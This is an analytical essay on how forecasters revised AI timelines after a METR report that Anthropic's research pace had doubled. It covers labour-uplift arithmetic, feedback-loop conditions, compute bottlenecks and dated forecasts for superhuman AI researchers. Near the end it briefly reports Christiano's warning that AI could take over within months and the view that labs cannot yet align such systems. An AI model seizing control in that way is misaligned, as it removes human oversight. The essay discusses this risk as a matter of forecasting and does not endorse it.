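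That criticism is a little harsh. Before November, the public had to rely mainly on claims from Anthropic, which was selling the models and preparing to sell its shares. METR's estimate was not much higher than Anthropic's, but METR had less to gain from a high number and had seen the internal data. Forecasters who had discounted Anthropic's claims therefore had good reason to discount METR's less.

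METR's report drew a much larger reaction than the 26% figure in September. Mowshowitz wrote on 18 November that many people were reevaluating their timelines in response. Cotra called the report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years, and thought that, taken naively, it pointed to much shorter timelines than most researchers outside the labs had projected.

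## Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson on how fast a feedback loop could run

METR measured how fast Anthropic's models had been improving. The day after its report came out, Cotra used the doubling of that pace to estimate how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers, and asked what would happen if AI's help kept growing. Davidson took up the second question the following week. He thinks the evidence that AI research will be automated early is much stronger than the evidence that progress would then keep accelerating.

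### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

Cotra starts from effective compute. Because training compute and algorithmic efficiency multiply together, their growth rates add up when measured in logarithms. Call the growth rate of training compute a and that of algorithmic efficiency b, so that overall progress runs at a + b. If this doubles while a stays the same, algorithms have to supply the whole increase:

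new algorithmic rate ÷ old algorithmic rate = (2(a + b) − a) ÷ b = 2 + a/b

For example, a lab might use four times as much training compute each year and make its algorithms four times as efficient, so that its effective compute grows 16-fold. Doubling that pace means two 16-fold increases a year, or 256-fold growth. Training compute still contributes only a factor of 4, so algorithms have to contribute a factor of 64. That is three fourfold improvements a year instead of one, so algorithmic progress has to be three times as fast. If training compute had been growing only half as fast as algorithmic efficiency, algorithmic progress would have to be 2.5 times as fast.

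Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable but uses 2 to 3, because she is unsure how big the speed-up is and how much of it comes from AI.

Better algorithms in turn require experiments as well as researchers. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, compares this to the Manhattan Project, where physicists who thought twice as fast would not have halved the time to an atomic bomb. To combine the two inputs, Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics that multiplies the inputs together after raising each to a fixed power. She assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, which makes both powers one half:

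algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same experiment compute, four times the labour doubles algorithmic progress and nine times the labour triples it. Cotra's range of 2 to 3 therefore corresponds to a labour uplift of 4 to 9.

Each step magnifies any error in the starting figure. The table applies the same arithmetic to other paces, with a/b between 0.5 and 1.

| Overall pace compared with before | Algorithmic progress | Labour uplift |
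|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.45 to 1.6 times | 2.1 to 2.6 |
| 1.7 times | 2.05 to 2.4 times | 4.2 to 5.8 |
| 2 times | 2.5 to 3 times | 6.3 to 9 |
| 3 times | 4 to 5 times | 16 to 25 |
| 4 times | 5.5 to 7 times | 30 to 49 |
| 8 times | 11.5 to 15 times | 132 to 225 |

METR would not have been surprised by any pace from 1.3 to 3 times the old one, which corresponds to an uplift of 2 to 25. The result depends just as much on giving labour and compute equal weights. If labour had a weight of 0.7 and compute 0.3, Cotra's range of 4 to 9 would fall to between 2.7 and 4.8. With the weights reversed, it would rise to between 10 and 39.

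Cotra also corrects for ideas getting harder to find, so the uplift has to keep growing to hold the new pace. For example, a lab that used to triple its algorithmic efficiency every year might get a labour uplift of 4, which would double its pace of algorithmic progress. After four months it would be four months ahead of its old schedule, with algorithms 1.44 times as efficient as they would have been. If the effort needed for the next improvement rises in proportion to efficiency, the lab would then need 1.44 times the effort. Because progress grows with the square root of labour, that would take 2.08 times the labour, or an uplift of 8.3. Keeping the doubled pace for a full year would take an uplift of 36.

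With this correction, Cotra estimates that the necessary uplift after several months of faster progress at Anthropic is about 10. She compares it to a time warp in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day that passes outside. This is more than giving each researcher the output of a team of ten, because ten people get much less than ten times as much done per hour as one. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved such an uplift however many people it hired.

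### Do the staff reports support it?

Cotra notes that her figure agrees surprisingly well with the 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's employees reported in October. The agreement is weak support for her figure, because her arithmetic could give almost anything from 2 to 25 even before correcting for ideas getting harder to find, and the employees' number comes from emoji votes on Slack.

The best reason to distrust such votes is a controlled experiment that METR ran between February and June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster (Dubach 2026).

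That result is out of date because it describes the tools of early 2025. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones. These estimates correspond to working about 1.2 and 1.04 times as fast. Both confidence intervals include zero effect, and the one for the returning developers runs from 38% less time to 9% more.

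METR called these results an unreliable signal and thought they were probably a lower bound on how much AI helped. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, so the experiment tended to miss the tasks on which AI helped most. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Some developers ran several agents at once and found it hard to say how long each task took.

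These experiments can't refute a 12-fold uplift at Anthropic a year later with stronger, unreleased models, but they show that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up. In the 2025 study, developers believed tasks took about 0.8 times as long with AI when they took 1.19 times as long, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of 1.5. The same error would turn Anthropic's 12 into 8, still close to Cotra's estimate. But the error could easily be larger now, because employees who have delegated most of their work for months have little recent experience of doing it without AI.

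How fast the uplift grows matters as much as its level. Anthropic's researchers put it at about 4 in March and 12 in October, a threefold rise in seven months. In the example above, the uplift has to rise 3.6-fold in that time just to keep algorithmic progress at twice its old pace. The two polls are too different to compare closely, but even a very large, fast-growing uplift does not guarantee further acceleration.

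### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

Davidson divides the feedback loop into three stages. More capable models supply more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces more capable models. He asks whether this loop can accelerate while compute stays fixed.

To write the condition as a formula, give each stage a number. When algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%, AI's research labour rises by p%. When labour rises by 1%, total research effort rises by q%. And each doubling of effort buys r doublings of efficiency, so the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last. The loop speeds up if:

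p × q × r > 1

If the product is below 1, each improvement adds less effort than the next one needs, so the loop slows down. At exactly 1, progress continues at a steady pace.

In the simplest version, AI labour grows in proportion to efficiency and compute is no constraint, so p and q are both 1 and whether progress speeds up depends on r. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes four months. If r is 2, each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before, and ten of them, a roughly thousandfold improvement, take 13 months, with the last five taking two of those months. If r is 1, every doubling takes four months and ten take 40. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer than the one before, and ten take more than eight years.

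A moderate change in r can therefore make the difference between an explosion and a slow decline. Cotra weights labour and compute equally, which makes q one half, so the loop with an r of 2 no longer accelerates.

Davidson used METR's report to update his view of each stage. He now thinks the link from capability to labour is much stronger than he had believed, because research labour at Anthropic seems to have grown enormously while ECI scores rose by only about two years' worth of progress. He raised his estimate of the link from labour to effort only slightly. He also raised his estimate of the last link a little, because part of the recent acceleration seems to have come from AI progress getting easier rather than from more research effort.

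He points out that anyone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration should instead raise their estimate of the last stage, since something must have made progress faster. This does not apply if other inputs, such as hiring or experiment compute, also grew much faster than before. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, considers experiment compute a likely driver.

### Superintelligence within a year?

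Cotra writes in her subtitle that if acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". She considers it a reasonable default that AI will speed up researchers more and more as it improves. Häggström (2026), in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, reads her word "naively" as an acknowledgement that the calculation is oversimplified. Cotra had not seen the unredacted report when she wrote, and she described her model of labour and compute as very simple.

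Linch suggests that compounding might look like this year's doubled pace followed by a fourfold and then an eightfold speed-up. Going by the table above, moving from twice to four times the old pace requires the labour uplift to rise from between 6 and 9 to between 30 and 49, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find. The next step takes it well past 100. AI might achieve that once it no longer has to wait for people, but the first doubling doesn't imply the later ones. Linch argues that even if the doubling is a one-time jump, reasonable extrapolations allow for superhuman AI as early as 2028 or 2029.

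Davidson's toy model gives a similar answer to Cotra's. According to Lifland and colleagues, who used it as one of several methods for estimating when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive, it predicts superintelligence in around a year. That prediction is conditional on a "software-only singularity", a software feedback loop in which p × q × r stays above 1. Whether such a loop will take hold is the most disputed question, and Davidson thinks it "could still go either way". An unconditional forecast would also have to multiply by the probability that it does.

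An earlier model shows what a forecast like this needs as inputs. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, adapted a standard economic model of growth in which new ideas become harder to find. It has four main inputs:

- **The initial speed-up**, meaning how much faster software improves once a lab deploys AI that can fully automate AI research. This sets the length of the first doubling.
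- **The returns to software research**, or r, which determine whether later doublings take more or less time.
- **The distance to the limits of software**, since algorithms can't become more efficient forever. If only five doublings remain, the acceleration in the example above stops before its most dramatic phase.
- **Diminishing returns to parallel labour.** A million copies of an AI researcher duplicate some of each other's work and have to wait for each other's results, just as a very large human team would.

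The last input is the reason for Cotra's time warp. A lab gets nearly the full benefit if AI makes each researcher think faster, but much of the same labour is wasted if it comes in the form of thousands of additional workers, so a headcount of AI agents would exaggerate their effect.

The one-year figure is plausible if the loop accelerates. In the example with an r of 2, a thousandfold improvement took 13 months without any extreme assumption about the starting pace. But with an r of 1 it took more than three years, so the model's estimates are only as precise as its inputs, which nobody has measured well.

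### Can labour replace compute?

The main objection to a software-only loop is that a fixed number of chips limits how many experiments a lab can run. Cotra's formula leaves out this limit because it is a Cobb-Douglas function, in which enough extra labour can always make up for missing compute.

The elasticity of substitution, which Demirer and colleagues put at only 0.25 between AI's code and human review, is 1 in a Cobb-Douglas function. The general version, with equal weights and with L for labour and K for experiment compute, is:

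algorithmic progress = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity

Below 1, extra labour helps less and less, and progress approaches a ceiling. The table assumes compute keeps growing at its old rate, and its last column again uses a/b between 0.5 and 1.

| Elasticity | Uplift needed to double algorithmic progress | Uplift needed to triple it | Ceiling on algorithmic progress | Ceiling on overall pace |
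|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 4 | 9 | None | None |
| 0.8 | 4.6 | 14 | 16 times | 8.5 to 11 times |
| 0.67 | 5.8 | 42 | 4 times | 2.5 to 3 times |
| 0.5 | Unreachable | Unreachable | 2 times | 1.5 to 1.7 times |

With an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of AI labour could double Anthropic's overall pace. In the first version of his post, on 12 November, Davidson wrote that METR's finding ruled out strong bottleneck views of this kind, which he had seen economists endorse. Six days later he wrote only that it "counts against the most extreme bottleneck view". The weaker wording is better supported. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but labs use other compute for experiments. Also, even the lowest elasticity in the table comes close to allowing a pace of 1.5 times the old one, which is well within METR's range.

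The present pace also isn't enough to tell which of the other rows is right. If the staff's 12-fold uplift were accurate, overall progress would be 1.7 to 1.9 times as fast as before with an elasticity of 0.67, and 2.2 to 2.6 times as fast under Cobb-Douglas. METR's "about twice" fits both ranges reasonably well. But Anthropic would already be close to its ceiling with an elasticity of 0.67, while under Cobb-Douglas there would be no ceiling. Davidson finds the moderate views, in which compute caps the speed-up at several times today's pace, most plausible.

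Poor substitution between labour and compute can also end a loop's early acceleration. Under Cobb-Douglas, q stays at one half however much labour AI adds. With an elasticity of 0.67, q starts at one half but falls to 0.22 by the time labour has grown 12-fold, because compute has become the scarcer input. The product of p and r must then exceed 4.5 for the loop to keep accelerating, up from 2 at the start.

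One reply is that better researchers need fewer experiments. If AI can learn as much from one training run as people learn from two, that has the same effect as doubling the lab's experiment compute. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the best of a few experts on TasteVal's research problems. If that held for all of a lab's experiments, it would raise the ceiling on algorithmic progress in the 0.67 row from 4 times to about 9. This is probably the strongest answer to the objection, because it depends on AI's judgement, which has no obvious limit near the human level. But the efficiency gain may not hold for research that lacks TasteVal's clear scores.

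METR found no obvious bottleneck for the next year, which favours a fast loop, but Davidson gives this only a little weight because METR was not confident about it. He also suggests that some algorithms may work, or show their advantage, only in very large models, a problem that clever experiment design would not solve. If much past progress came from discovering such methods as training runs grew, a lab that could not keep scaling up would run out of them, even with unlimited research labour and plenty of small experiments.

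Davidson still expects a large change even if the feedback loop fades. In his first version, he estimated that full automation of AI research would make progress two to three times as fast without further acceleration, and added that "we can't handle that". He did not give the baseline for this figure. If it is the pace before AI helped much, Anthropic may already have achieved most of that speedup.

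### What the 26% adds

Neither Cotra nor Davidson uses Anthropic's automation index in these calculations, but Häggström treats the share of research already automated as central to how near RSI is. He presents Anthropic's chart of that share alongside METR's report.

The index is most relevant to the labour uplift, but only as a loose check. If the 26% were a share of working hours, and the work that Claude led took people no time at all, staff would be 1.35 times as productive. For a tenfold uplift, they would also have to do the other 74% more than seven times as fast, including all the work in which they still made the decisions. If work at AL2 or below made up 8% of hours and AI did not speed it up, the uplift could not exceed 12.5-fold. A tenfold uplift is therefore compatible with the index only if Claude saves people a great deal of time on work that it doesn't lead.

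The index contains no information about how fast training compute grows compared with algorithms, how well labour can replace experiments, or how quickly ideas get harder to find. Future readings might help estimate p, the link from capability to labour, if Anthropic published them next to its AECI scores. Even then, the share that Claude leads can't exceed 100%, while the amount of labour it supplies could keep growing long after that, and Davidson's loop depends on that later growth.

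## The AI Futures Project's revised forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project used METR's finding to revise its dates. On 10 November, five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of SAR before 2029, and his co-authors had expected it later than he did. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028.

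METR's report was the biggest single reason for the change, and Anthropic's automation levels were only one of several inputs.

### The forecasts before November

On 16 August, Lifland and colleagues' main forecasts were for an easier milestone, the Automated Coder (AC). They assumed that AI would progress as fast as technically feasible.

| Author | 10% chance of AC by | Even odds by | 90% chance by |
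|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The change in November was larger than it looks because SAR is a higher standard than AC. In August, Lifland thought even an Automated Coder had a 50% chance of arriving by January 2030. By November, he thought AI able to replace the world's best researchers would probably exist by the end of 2027, so his forecast had moved at least two years earlier.

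The group wants AI development to slow down. In November it called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because it thinks that companies are not on track to align a SAR and that China could probably steal the recipe for training one. It has pushed its dates later in the past, despite any suspicion that it would always find reasons to bring them forward. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives Kokotajlo's median as 2028 in April 2025, the end of 2029 that August, and December 2030 by January 2026.

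*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, which the group published in December 2025, put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. A significant reason was that it assumed AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. METR later challenged this assumption in its report.

Then the dates moved earlier again. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's AC median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August it had moved to November 2027.

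### From a doubling to a speed-up of 1.7

METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the increase. To compare this with their model, Lifland and colleagues needed the part of the speed-up that came from AI, which they put at 1.7. Two simple calculations both give about that figure:

- If AI supplied 0.8 of the additional 1.0, Anthropic would have moved at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. AI multiplied that pace by 2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.67.
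- If the causes multiply instead of adding up, AI supplied 80% of a doubling, which is 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74.

The choice between these formulas matters much less than the uncertainty about METR's numbers. With the second formula and the same 80% attributed to AI, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall pace would put AI's contribution between 1.2 and 2.4. If the pace had doubled but AI had caused only half of the increase, its contribution would be 1.4.

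Lifland and colleagues calculate that a 1.7x speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. This seems to contradict the group's grading of the scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had been roughly 65% as fast as predicted. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July, and the August update gave a range of 70% to 90%.

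However, the grading averaged many predictions, while the five months refer only to AI's effect on the pace of research. In August, AI's help with research was one of the measures furthest behind the scenario, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. If METR is right, AI's contribution to research is now ahead of the scenario's schedule, even though overall progress was behind it a few months earlier.

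### Why the August model gave this under 4%

Even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive of the three sets, the August model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold in November 2026. A simpler calculation from the same post helps to explain why. It tracks coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assumes that the part above 1 doubles at a constant rate:

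uplift after t months = 1 + (uplift today − 1) × 2^(t ÷ doubling time)

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The part above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. That puts AC in May 2028. (The full model gave an earlier date, mainly because the doubling time in it gets shorter as AI takes over more coding tasks.)

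After only three months the formula gives an uplift of about 2.5. In Cotra's model, an uplift of 2.5 for all research labour, with experiment compute growing as before, would make overall progress about 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. Progress 1.7 times as fast requires an uplift of at least 4.2. For the uplift to rise from 2 to 4.2 in three months, the part above 1 would have had to double every 1.8 months.

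The inputs were low partly because Kokotajlo had discounted what Anthropic's staff reported. In a survey that spring, they had put their uplift at about 4. The trend in such surveys, corrected for Mythos Preview, which was unusually strong for its date, suggested that uplift was doubling about every 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used an uplift of 2 because he also considered METR's experiments with developers and a private estimate of 1.7 by Ryan Greenblatt. He used a doubling time of five months partly out of deference to Greenblatt and Lifland, who thought uplift was growing more slowly.

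Without these discounts, the formula predicts an uplift of between 11 and 13 by October, and Anthropic's staff reported about 12 that month. The raw surveys therefore predicted the next survey well. They may still have overstated the true uplift throughout, but METR's estimate would not have surprised a reader who took them at face value.

The 4% was also the model's output, not the forecasters' full opinion. They adjust its results for errors they can't identify, and in August those adjustments mostly led to later dates. Lifland wrote that making the same kind of adjustment to the *AI 2027* model had improved his forecast. Halstead thought the model was too confident and cut its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. Unknown errors can also make a forecast too slow, as the November update suggests.

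### The simple extrapolations

The November update used several methods to date SAR.

| Method | Date for SAR | What the date mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 | The recent pace of progress |
| Labour uplift, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 | Reports by staff |
| Uplift per ECI point | December 2027 | Reports by staff |
| Uplift per ECI point, other version | July 2027 | The assumption that AI gave no meaningful help 12 months earlier |
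| Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 | The R&D Automation Index |
| Davidson's toy model | During 2027 | The assumption that a software feedback loop accelerates |
| Full model, filtered | February 2027 | METR's estimate for November |
| Full model, filtered twice | Later than February 2027 | METR's estimate, plus a speed-up of 1.2 in May |

The research taste method estimates when AI will choose and interpret experiments well enough to replace the best human researchers. It gives July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its parameters. The method leaves out any further acceleration from AI's help, but the date is still much earlier than in a forecast that assumes the old pace, because doubling the speed closes a two-year gap in one year.

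TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn's test of research judgement, provides an outside check on this method. In August, Kokotajlo and Lifland both estimated that the best researchers' taste was about four times as good as a median researcher's. If AI matched the median researcher in September 2026 and its taste doubled every three months, as the models' efficiency on TasteVal did, it would match the best researchers in March 2027. But the quality of the models' best answers doubled only about every 15 months, and at that rate AI would not match the best researchers until March 2029. Neither measure is quite what the AI Futures Project means by taste, but the choice between them changes the date by two years.

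The labour uplift method gives the latest date. Lifland and colleagues think its exponential curve may be too conservative, and the curve also leaves out the extra speed from automating research. But the staff reports the method starts from may be too high.

The method based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) starts from the premise that each additional ECI point must recently have been multiplying uplift by a larger factor. For illustration, ten points multiply uplift by about 1.6 if each point multiplies it by 1.05, and by about 4 if each point multiplies it by 1.15. The AI Futures Project assumed that the factor per point would keep rising in a straight line. The forecast date is earlier if AI gave no meaningful help a year ago, because the same speed-up must then have happened over fewer ECI points, which makes the trend steeper.

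### Filtering the full model

The full AI Futures Model simulates many possible paths for AI. Each simulation draws values for the uncertain quantities, such as how fast AI's research taste improves. It then projects AI progress over time, as AI speeds up research and faster research produces better AI.

Lifland and colleagues kept the model and its August parameter ranges, but used only the simulations in which AI sped up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026, matching METR's estimate. Half of these simulations reached SAR by February 2027, three months after the update came out.

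A made-up example shows why this changes the date so much. Suppose that in 96 of 100 simulations, AI adds little by November and SAR arrives in 2028 or later, while in the other four, the speed-up reaches 1.7 and SAR arrives in 2027. The median of all 100 falls in 2028 or later. The filter removes the 96 and leaves the other four unchanged, so the median moves to 2027.

The surviving simulations reach SAR early because a speed-up of 1.7 by November requires AI that is already good at research or improving very quickly. In the median case, AI's taste matched a median researcher's by September 2026, a higher level than the straight-line method usually assumes. The full model also includes the further speed-up from automation, which the straight-line method leaves out.

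The second filter also requires that AI was speeding up progress 1.2-fold in May. This moves SAR later, because a higher speed-up in May implies slower growth afterwards. From that starting point, the part of the speed-up above 1 rose from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, a factor of 3.5. A simulation that started from 1.1 would have needed a sevenfold rise. Most of the simulations that passed only the first filter had grown faster than the second one allows.

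The February date is the least convincing result, partly because the filter takes 1.7 as given, even though METR was uncertain about both the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it. Someone who trusted the August model would combine it with METR's evidence. If that evidence were ten times as likely in a world where AI had sped up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 as in a world where it had not, a 4% prior probability would rise to 29%. Reaching 50% would require a likelihood ratio of 24.

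The other reason is that the filter keeps only simulations that were very unlikely under the model. Forecasters usually choose their parameters with the middle of the range in mind, but the surviving combinations are at the edge. If something the model leaves out caused Anthropic's speed-up, the filter will select simulations that happen to produce a similar speed-up for other reasons, and their later results may be quite different from what actually happens.

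The filtered date of February comes from the same August model as the 4%. After such a surprise, it is reasonable to put little trust in that model and give its 4% little weight against METR's evidence, but the same doubt then applies to the date. The AI Futures Project forecast only that SAR was likely at some point in 2027. February is better read as what the August model would imply if METR's central estimate were correct.

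### How much the methods overlap

Most of the methods give a date in 2027, but several use some of the same evidence. The straight-line taste method is a simplified version of the full model, and the authors used the filtered simulations to choose plausible parameters for it. An error in METR's estimate would therefore affect both. The labour uplift method and one version of the ECI method use the same staff reports. METR also considered staff surveys in forming its overall judgement, so the surveys may have influenced the filtered model too.

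Anthropic's automation levels come from the same company but a different kind of record. Davidson's model gives a date in 2027 only if a software feedback loop takes hold.

The estimates that depend less on METR are late 2027 from the automation levels, December 2027 from the ECI method with staff reports, and mid-2028 from labour uplift. All three are earlier than Kokotajlo's August median for SAR, so the argument for earlier dates does not depend entirely on METR's estimate of the speed-up. However, the argument for SAR in the first half of 2027 depends on that estimate, because only the filtered model gives dates that early.

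In August, the group's model had three ways of estimating when AC would arrive, based on coding uplift, the leading AI company's revenue, and METR's time horizon. With Kokotajlo's estimates, all three gave similar dates, which he took as some reason for confidence. He said he had guessed the parameters and let the group calculate the results, so he had not set out to make the methods agree. But because he chose all the parameters, a mistaken view of how fast AI was improving could have skewed every method in the same direction. Three months later, he moved his forecast sharply earlier.

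The people involved also overlap. Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on Cotra's post before she published it, and Greenblatt, whose estimates Kokotajlo had used in August, helped her with the modelling. Cotra and the AI Futures Project both started from METR's report and concluded that very rapid progress could come within about a year. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than two independent studies would provide.

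### What the authors think went wrong

Lifland and colleagues examined why their model had predicted progress that was too slow. They considered different parameter values and changes to the model's structure, but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. One of their leading candidate explanations concerns coding by AI that is close to the Automated Coder milestone.

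This would fit the model's history, since the December version assumed smaller speed-ups before full automation of coding. Nearly complete automation could also plausibly help more than a model predicts. If AI can write the code for 90% of planned experiments, researchers can choose more experiments of that kind instead of waiting for the remaining 10%. This would fit the researcher's comment to METR that people at Anthropic now try far more ideas.

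Halstead had mentioned two other weaknesses in August. The model's input data had not been updated since December, and by the summer he had raised his forecast of AI companies' investment. The model also accounted only roughly for a rumoured "pretraining overhang", gains that companies had not yet fully used, which might make progress in 2026 faster than the trend. If such an overhang caused much of the acceleration, AI contributed less than 1.7 and the August model was less wrong than it appears. METR, however, thought AI was the main cause of the acceleration.

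These explanations have different consequences for 2027. If AI helps more than expected before it can do all the coding, its help should keep growing, which makes the early dates more plausible. An overhang would eventually run out. Lifland and colleagues updated their dates without knowing which explanation was right, and they asked readers to point out mistakes.

### From SAR to TED-AI

If SAR arrived at the start of July 2027, AI would have six months to progress from replacing AI researchers to beating top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is the threshold for TED-AI. A 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 therefore implies a considerable chance of a very fast takeoff, unless SAR comes early in the year.

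In August, the AI Futures Project had revised its forecasting model to include the time a company takes to train an AI model with better algorithms, since the algorithms help only after that training. This reduced the estimated chance of very fast takeoffs. Halstead also allowed for delays that the forecasting model leaves out, and gave a 25% probability that at least six months would pass between AC and TED-AI.

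In his reply to the forecast, Tadepalli argues that METR's report has no bearing on the step from SAR to TED-AI.

### Other forecasters

In *I was seriously wrong* (19 November 2026), Croxton reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027, because AI was speeding up research and could create a runaway loop.

Mowshowitz lists new predictions by Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, as another prominent reaction to METR's report. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano thinks that very rapid progress is coming very soon and that AI could take over within six to 12 months. Christiano called for a pause until companies are much better at alignment and security. His takeover warning describes a risk and does not mean that he expects SAR on a particular date. Davidson also credited METR's report with shortening his timelines.

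Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of these changes but worried that some people were overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He wrote that a plan should not assume that the crucial events will happen that year, or that they won't.

The writer Ramez Naam did not join the move towards shorter timelines. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections of METR's time horizon with data on how AI performs on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the projected horizon was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. If the horizon doubles every four months, a 33-fold gap is a delay of about 20 months. Naam thinks the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections imply.

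This is a strong objection to forecasts that treat benchmark tasks as equivalent to real work. It weakens the November update less, since that update relied more on the speed of progress, research taste and uplift than on task length. But METR's doubling also applies to well-specified tasks, and if AI is improving much more slowly at the messy parts of research, the dates based on that doubling are too early.

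## Karthik Tadepalli's case against superintelligence in 2027

Karthik Tadepalli, who writes the blog Beyond Imitation, at first largely confirmed METR's findings in an explainer. On 22 November he wrote that he had become less and less comfortable with that position and that people were changing their forecasts too quickly. He had thought through what a very large labour uplift would imply and had seen new evidence from a survey of OpenAI's researchers and from Google DeepMind's return to the front of the field. He still accepts that Anthropic's progress sped up, but doubts that AI's help was the main cause, and doubts even more that superintelligence will follow within a year.

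### From AI research to everything else

Tadepalli first objects to the forecast that TED-AI will arrive before 2028. He points out that METR studied only how AI affects AI research. The AI Futures Project's model treats the step from SAR to TED-AI as one more stage of that research, so anything that speeds up the research also brings TED-AI closer. People who expect superintelligence much later usually reject that assumption because they think AI will also need data from other fields. To beat the best trial lawyers, for instance, AI might need years of records of how juries responded to particular arguments, which training experiments could not produce.

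Suppose METR's report raises someone's probability of SAR in 2027 from 40% to 70%. If she thinks TED-AI would follow before 2028 in half of those cases, her probability of TED-AI rises from 20% to 35%. If she thinks it would follow in a tenth of them, her probability rises only from 4% to 7%. METR's report gives her little reason to change that fraction, except that an earlier SAR leaves more of the year for TED-AI to follow.

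Tadepalli finds it plausible that tasks without a clear measure of success will hold AI back, but says he hasn't thought about this enough to join the debate. Patel observes that methods developed for one narrow measure often work elsewhere. This partly answers the concern, though more convincingly for algorithms than for data that nobody has collected.

### Experiment compute as a rival explanation

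METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but Tadepalli notes that it did not rule out faster growth in experiment compute. His earlier calculations and Cotra's both assumed that experiment compute had stayed on trend.

"On trend" here refers to the level of experiment compute. If a lab used to double its experiment compute every year, it is on trend a year later with twice as much, and at twice the trend level with four times as much. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt that Tadepalli uses, experiment compute at twice its trend level makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI helps researchers no more than before. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, AI labour and everything else account for the remaining factor of 2 ÷ 1.24 ≈ 1.61. Compute then explains 31% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale.

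Cotra's simpler formula, in which labour and experiment compute matter equally, gives nearly the same answer for a doubling and can be used for other amounts. The ranges again allow for training compute having grown at anywhere from half the rate of algorithmic efficiency to the same rate.

| Experiment compute compared with trend | Overall pace from this alone | Labour uplift still needed to double the pace |
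|---|---|---|
| On trend | Unchanged | 6.3 to 9 |
| 2 times | 1.21 to 1.28 times | 3.1 to 4.5 |
| 3 times | 1.37 to 1.49 times | 2.1 to 3 |
| 4 times | 1.5 to 1.67 times | 1.6 to 2.3 |

Tadepalli expects experiment compute to matter about as much as AI's help. In Cotra's formula, the two contribute equally when each is 2.5 to 3 times its old level, so the doubling of compute in his example would fall slightly short of an equal contribution. It would still halve the uplift needed from AI.

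Tadepalli argues well that Anthropic did add experiment compute. More productive researchers get more out of each chip. In Cotra's formula, a labour uplift of 4 doubles the algorithmic progress from an additional chip, so a lab has a strong reason to give its researchers more chips. Kaplan's December article also fits this account. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had become the main source of capability growth, but that compute was still perhaps the most important resource for AI R&D, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. Sam McCandlish added that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is less than outsiders tend to assume.

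Neither statement shows that experiment compute grew faster than before. The most direct test would be a history of how Anthropic divides its compute, one of the three subjects of its September report.

If Anthropic bought more experiment compute because AI had made its researchers better, then AI caused part of that increase too. But the distinction still matters for forecasts, because a software feedback loop is supposed to run without more chips, and a lab whose experiment compute is already at three times the trend level needs even more chips to get the same boost again.

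### What would researchers give up to keep AI?

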